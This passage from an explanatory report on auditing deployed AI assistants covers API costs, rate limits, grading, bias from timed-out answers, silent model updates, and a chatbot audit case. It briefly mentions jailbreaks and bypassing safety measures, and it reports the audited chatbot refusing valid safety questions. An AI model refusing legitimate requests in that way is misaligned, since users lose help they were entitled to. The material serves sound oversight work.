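Those are the prices of Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The table repeats the calculation for other models, using the limits for each company's lowest standard paid tier from Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Compare models*. Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its two models at these prices on 17 November.

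| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of 29,956 queries | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $2,396 | 7.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $959 | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $24 | 1.9 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $1,917 | 1 hour |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $479 | 1 hour |

Anthropic limits Opus 5.5 to 400,000 output tokens a minute, so the audit's 45 million tokens of answers take at least 112 minutes. The limit of 4,000 requests a minute hardly matters, because it is high enough to send the whole audit in under eight minutes.

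OpenAI counts each request toward its limit of a million tokens a minute at the request's estimated length or the maximum answer length the user has set, whichever is larger. The one-hour figures for OpenAI count only the 2,000 tokens in each query, so an auditor who sets a maximum of 8,000 would need four hours. OpenAI recommends a maximum close to the expected length, but that would cut off the longest answers, which might have the prohibited part at the end. Anthropic counts only the tokens the model generates, so a generous maximum doesn't slow the audit.

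A monthly spending cap can delay an audit more than any per-minute limit. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows $500 a month, which pays for 15,625 of the Opus 5.5 queries. After that, the API stops answering until the first of the next month unless the auditor gets a higher limit. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, which returns the answers later, so the audit would cost $479, just under the cap. The auditor would still have to establish that batch requests reach the same system as customers' live ones.

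These figures go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* listed five paid tiers, the lowest with a limit of $100 a month. By late November, the company had replaced them with three. In September, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. Its successor costs 20% less.

Token counts can change too. The November edition of Anthropic's *Pricing* says that its newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. An auditor who budgeted $960 using an older model's token counts would spend about $1,250 on a newer one. Reasoning models cost even more, because customers also pay for the text a model generates while working out its answer. If Opus 5.5 used 4,500 tokens of reasoning before each 1,500-token answer, the audit would cost about $3,650. The most reliable way to estimate the cost is to send a hundred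 pilot queries and check the bill.

### Agent tasks and graders

An agent task can take dozens of calls and still produce only one pass-or-fail result. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, including $0.08 for running time. The price falls to about $0.43 if the model can reuse stored calculations for most of the input. At $0.58 each, 299 sessions cost about $173, and 29,956 cost about $17,400. The larger audit would also take about 30,000 hours of running time, or 12.5 days with 100 sessions running at once. Anthropic offers no batch discount on these sessions.

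Human grading can cost more than the queries. Suppose a person takes one minute to grade an answer and earns $30 an hour. Grading 29,956 answers would take about 500 hours and cost $15,000, more than 15 times the price of the queries to Opus 5.5. Grading 299 answers would take five hours and cost $150.

Grading with a language model is far cheaper. If the model reads 2,500 tokens and writes 100 for each answer, Haiku 5.5 could grade the larger audit for about $9 and Opus 5.5 for about $360. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the 29,956 answers, a person would need about five more hours to check the flagged answers. The auditor would also need human-labelled examples to measure the grader's miss rate.

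### Calls that return no answer

An API call can end without an answer because the auditor exceeded a rate limit, the server was overloaded, the connection timed out, or a filter blocked the text. An auditor who drops these calls and calculates the failure rate from the rest assumes that the missing answers would have failed as often as the others.

Replacing failed calls with new prompts is reasonable when the server is overloaded, because it then rejects requests regardless of their content. It is doubtful for timeouts, because long answers take longer to generate, and a full set of instructions for fraud is much longer than a refusal. Suppose the assistant gives prohibited answers to 2% of prompts, and 80% of those answers are so long that the call times out. Then only 0.41% of the answers that arrive are prohibited. An auditor who replaced each timed-out prompt with a new one until 299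 answers had arrived would see no prohibited answers 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% if every answer had arrived. Only about five calls would have timed out, which few auditors would find suspicious.

The auditor can avoid guessing by calculating the failure rate twice. If n prompts produce k failures and m missing answers, the failure rate in the sample lies between

k/n and (k + m)/n.

In the best case, every missing answer is acceptable, and in the worst case, every one is a failure. With 3,000 prompts, 12 observed failures and 90 missing answers, the failure rate in the sample is between 0.4% and 3.4%. Adding 95% limits for sampling error widens the range to about 0.2% to 4%. Sending more prompts will not narrow it much if 3% of the answers are still missing.

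The auditor should count missing answers as failures when deciding whether to certify a system, and as passes when deciding whether to fail it. In the 628-query plan, the assistant passes if failures and missing answers total at most two, and fails if the auditor sees at least 12 failures. With no failures but five missing answers, the result would be inconclusive. A plan that allows few failures leaves almost no room for missing answers, and a single one blocks the 29,956-query certificate.

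Retrying recovers most missing answers, but the auditor has to set the retry rules in advance. If the server rejected the request before the model began to answer, the auditor can safely send the same prompt later. After a timeout, the auditor should allow more time instead, because the assistant's answers vary. A prompt that first produced a long prohibited answer may get a short refusal on the second try, and the failure would disappear from the data. An answer that breaks off partway may already contain prohibited instructions, so the auditor should grade the part that arrived.

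The log should include every attempt. OpenAI's official software retries some failed requests automatically, so an auditor who relies on it could miss those failures, which still count toward the limit per minute. With Anthropic's API, the error for reaching the monthly spending cap has the same type as the error for sending requests too quickly, so a program that only retries could keep failing until the next month. The auditor should shuffle the prompts before starting so that, if the money runs out halfway, the answers collected are still a random sample.

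If a filter blocks a prohibited answer for every customer, the filter is part of the assistant, and the auditor can count the blocked answer as acceptable. If the filter applies only to the auditor's account, the answer counts as missing, because a customer might have received it.

### When the assistant changes partway through

Suppose an audit tests whether an assistant fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, and the provider updates the assistant halfway through. The old version fails on 0.2% of prompts and the new one on 1.6%. The average across the sample is 0.9%, so a large enough audit would certify the assistant, even though neither version has that failure rate and the one customers now use exceeds the limit.

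Changes like this can be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. They also cite three incidents that year in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions of the Grok chatbot on X.

A longer audit is more likely to include a change. Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes on live endpoints, about one for every 150 days that an endpoint was running. At that rate, an 8.3-hour audit has a 0.2% chance of spanning a change, and a 30-day audit has an 18% chance. The real chances are probably higher, because the count excludes changes that lasted less than four days.

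The simplest precaution is version pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of the model by name. But some names are aliases that the provider moves to newer models. In September, OpenAI's alias "gpt-daybreak-blue-latest" pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company said it would redirect the alias as new models came out. Some older OpenAI models have a date in their names, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", but the fixed version listed in *GPT-6 Astra* is just "gpt-6-astra", so an auditor can't tell from the name whether the company has revised the model since launch. Pinning also doesn't keep the provider's filters, hidden instructions or hardware from changing, so it might not have prevented the incidents of 2025.

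The auditor can check for changes by repeating fixed control prompts at regular intervals during the audit. The answers to these prompts don't count toward the failure rate. A check with B3IT takes 15 queries, so a daily check would use 1.5% of a 1,000-query daily allowance.

B3IT can detect that the model has changed, but not whether the change makes the assistant less safe. To check that, the auditor could use 50 borderline prompts that the assistant refuses about half the time. If it refused 25 of them one day and 40 the next, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The ordinary audit prompts are much less sensitive to changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate had doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the auditor would need about 4,700 answers from before the change and 4,700 from after.

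If the controls detect a change, only answers from the new version can support a certificate for it, so the zero-failure rule requires another 299 queries. A change detected by the controls has to be the only reason for restarting, because an auditor who blamed every prohibited answer on an update could keep restarting until a bad assistant passed.

Spreading the queries over time can reveal problems that occur only when the servers are busy, which an audit run on a single night might miss. For the 1,941-query plan, the auditor could send about 139 prompts a day for two weeks, at random times and in random order. Each day's answers would be a small random sample, and the auditor could compare the first week with the second. At the rate of change above, there is about a 9% chance of an update during the two weeks, so the plan should include money for some extra queries.

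### How long a certificate should last

The assistant can also change after the auditor has issued the certificate. At the same rate, there is about a 45% chance that the system will change before a 90-day certificate expires. Each certificate should therefore have an expiry date, and should end early if the provider retires the version, announces a change to its filters or instructions, or fails a control check. Providers can retire a version soon after releasing it. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and had withdrawn it from its own API by November 2026.

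Daily B3IT checks for 90 days take 1,350 queries, but they cost very little because each generates only one token. If a check detects a change, the customer can suspend the certificate and order a retest. The retest must be a full audit of the new version, which costs about $10 in queries for the 1% certificate.

### Auditing a chatbot through its public window

AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes a 2025 audit under much tighter limits. Verify AI, a testing firm separate from the foundation, audited a multinational insurance company's chatbot, which gave driving advice based on a public document of about 200 pages. Verify AI could see only the final answers and wasn't told which model the chatbot used or what safeguards the insurer had added.

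The chatbot accepted at most 300 characters at a time (about 50 words) and stopped answering after ten consecutive queries. Verify AI wrote its own scripts to run the conversations. It used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 questions that went beyond the chatbot's source document and 50,000 adversarial prompts, and made several hundred thousand queries in all. The 160,000 prompts alone would need at least 16,000 conversations at ten queries each. An auditor who wanted independent answers would have to start a new conversation for each prompt, because a chatbot's earlier answers can affect its later ones.

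The 300-character limit makes it impossible to test long jailbreaks, but this doesn't bias the audit if customers face the same limit, because the limit is then part of the system. A bigger concern is that Verify AI ran the tests in a staging environment, which is a separate copy of a system used for testing. The results apply to the public chatbot only if the two were the same.

Verify AI found that many of the answers it had scored as inaccurate were refusals to answer valid questions. Such a refusal is a failure for a chatbot meant to give safety advice, but it would pass under the assistant's rule against prohibited answers. An auditor who records refusals separately can calculate the failure rate under either standard from the same data.

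The audit took Verify AI about 38 hours of staff time and the insurer about eight. Verify AI also spent less than £1,000 on commercial models to write the test questions. Language models graded nearly all the answers, and people checked how reliable the graders were. Grading 160,000 answers by hand would have taken more than 2,600 hours at one minute each. The foundation's account doesn't include failure rates, so readers can't tell how strong a certificate the queries would have supported.

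### What auditors are allowed to do

Verify AI had the insurer's cooperation. An auditor without an agreement gets the same terms as any other customer, and thousands of requests for fraud instructions can look like misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they limit requests partly to prevent abuse. New Anthropic customers may start below the standard limits until they build up a history, so an auditor who opens a new account to avoid recognition may also be allowed fewer queries.

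Paying for API use doesn't guarantee an auditor access to every model. Anthropic lists Claude Mythos 5.1 as having limited availability, and offers some access only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI says that reaching a higher tier doesn't give a customer access to all its models. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, it tightened its restrictions on high-risk requests. Exame reports that the company acknowledged this could interfere with legitimate research and testing.

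Terms of service can restrict how an auditor works. OpenAI's terms of use, effective January 2024, banned users from bypassing rate limits or safety measures, for example. An auditor who spread queries over several accounts to escape a daily cap could break such a rule, and so could a red team that used jailbreaks. The assistant's audit is less likely to break it, because it sends ordinary user prompts at an ordinary rate. A provider that suspects abuse can still suspend the account, and the auditor then could not collect the remaining answers.

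In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed safe harbours for this kind of work. They asked AI companies not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. They argued that the companies' own researcher-access schemes were a poor substitute, because the companies choose who gets in. OpenAI's scheme at the time offered up to $1,000 in API credit, which would cover the $960 audit but not human grading. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles, such as account suspensions, came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from that law.

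The assistant's customer can write similar protection into its contract with the provider. The contract could permit the audit, set the query budget and the dates, and forbid the provider from suspending the auditor's accounts. The contract should not require the auditor to identify those accounts in advance, because the provider could then treat them differently. The auditor could give a list of them to a third party, who would reveal it only if the provider reported one of the accounts for abuse.
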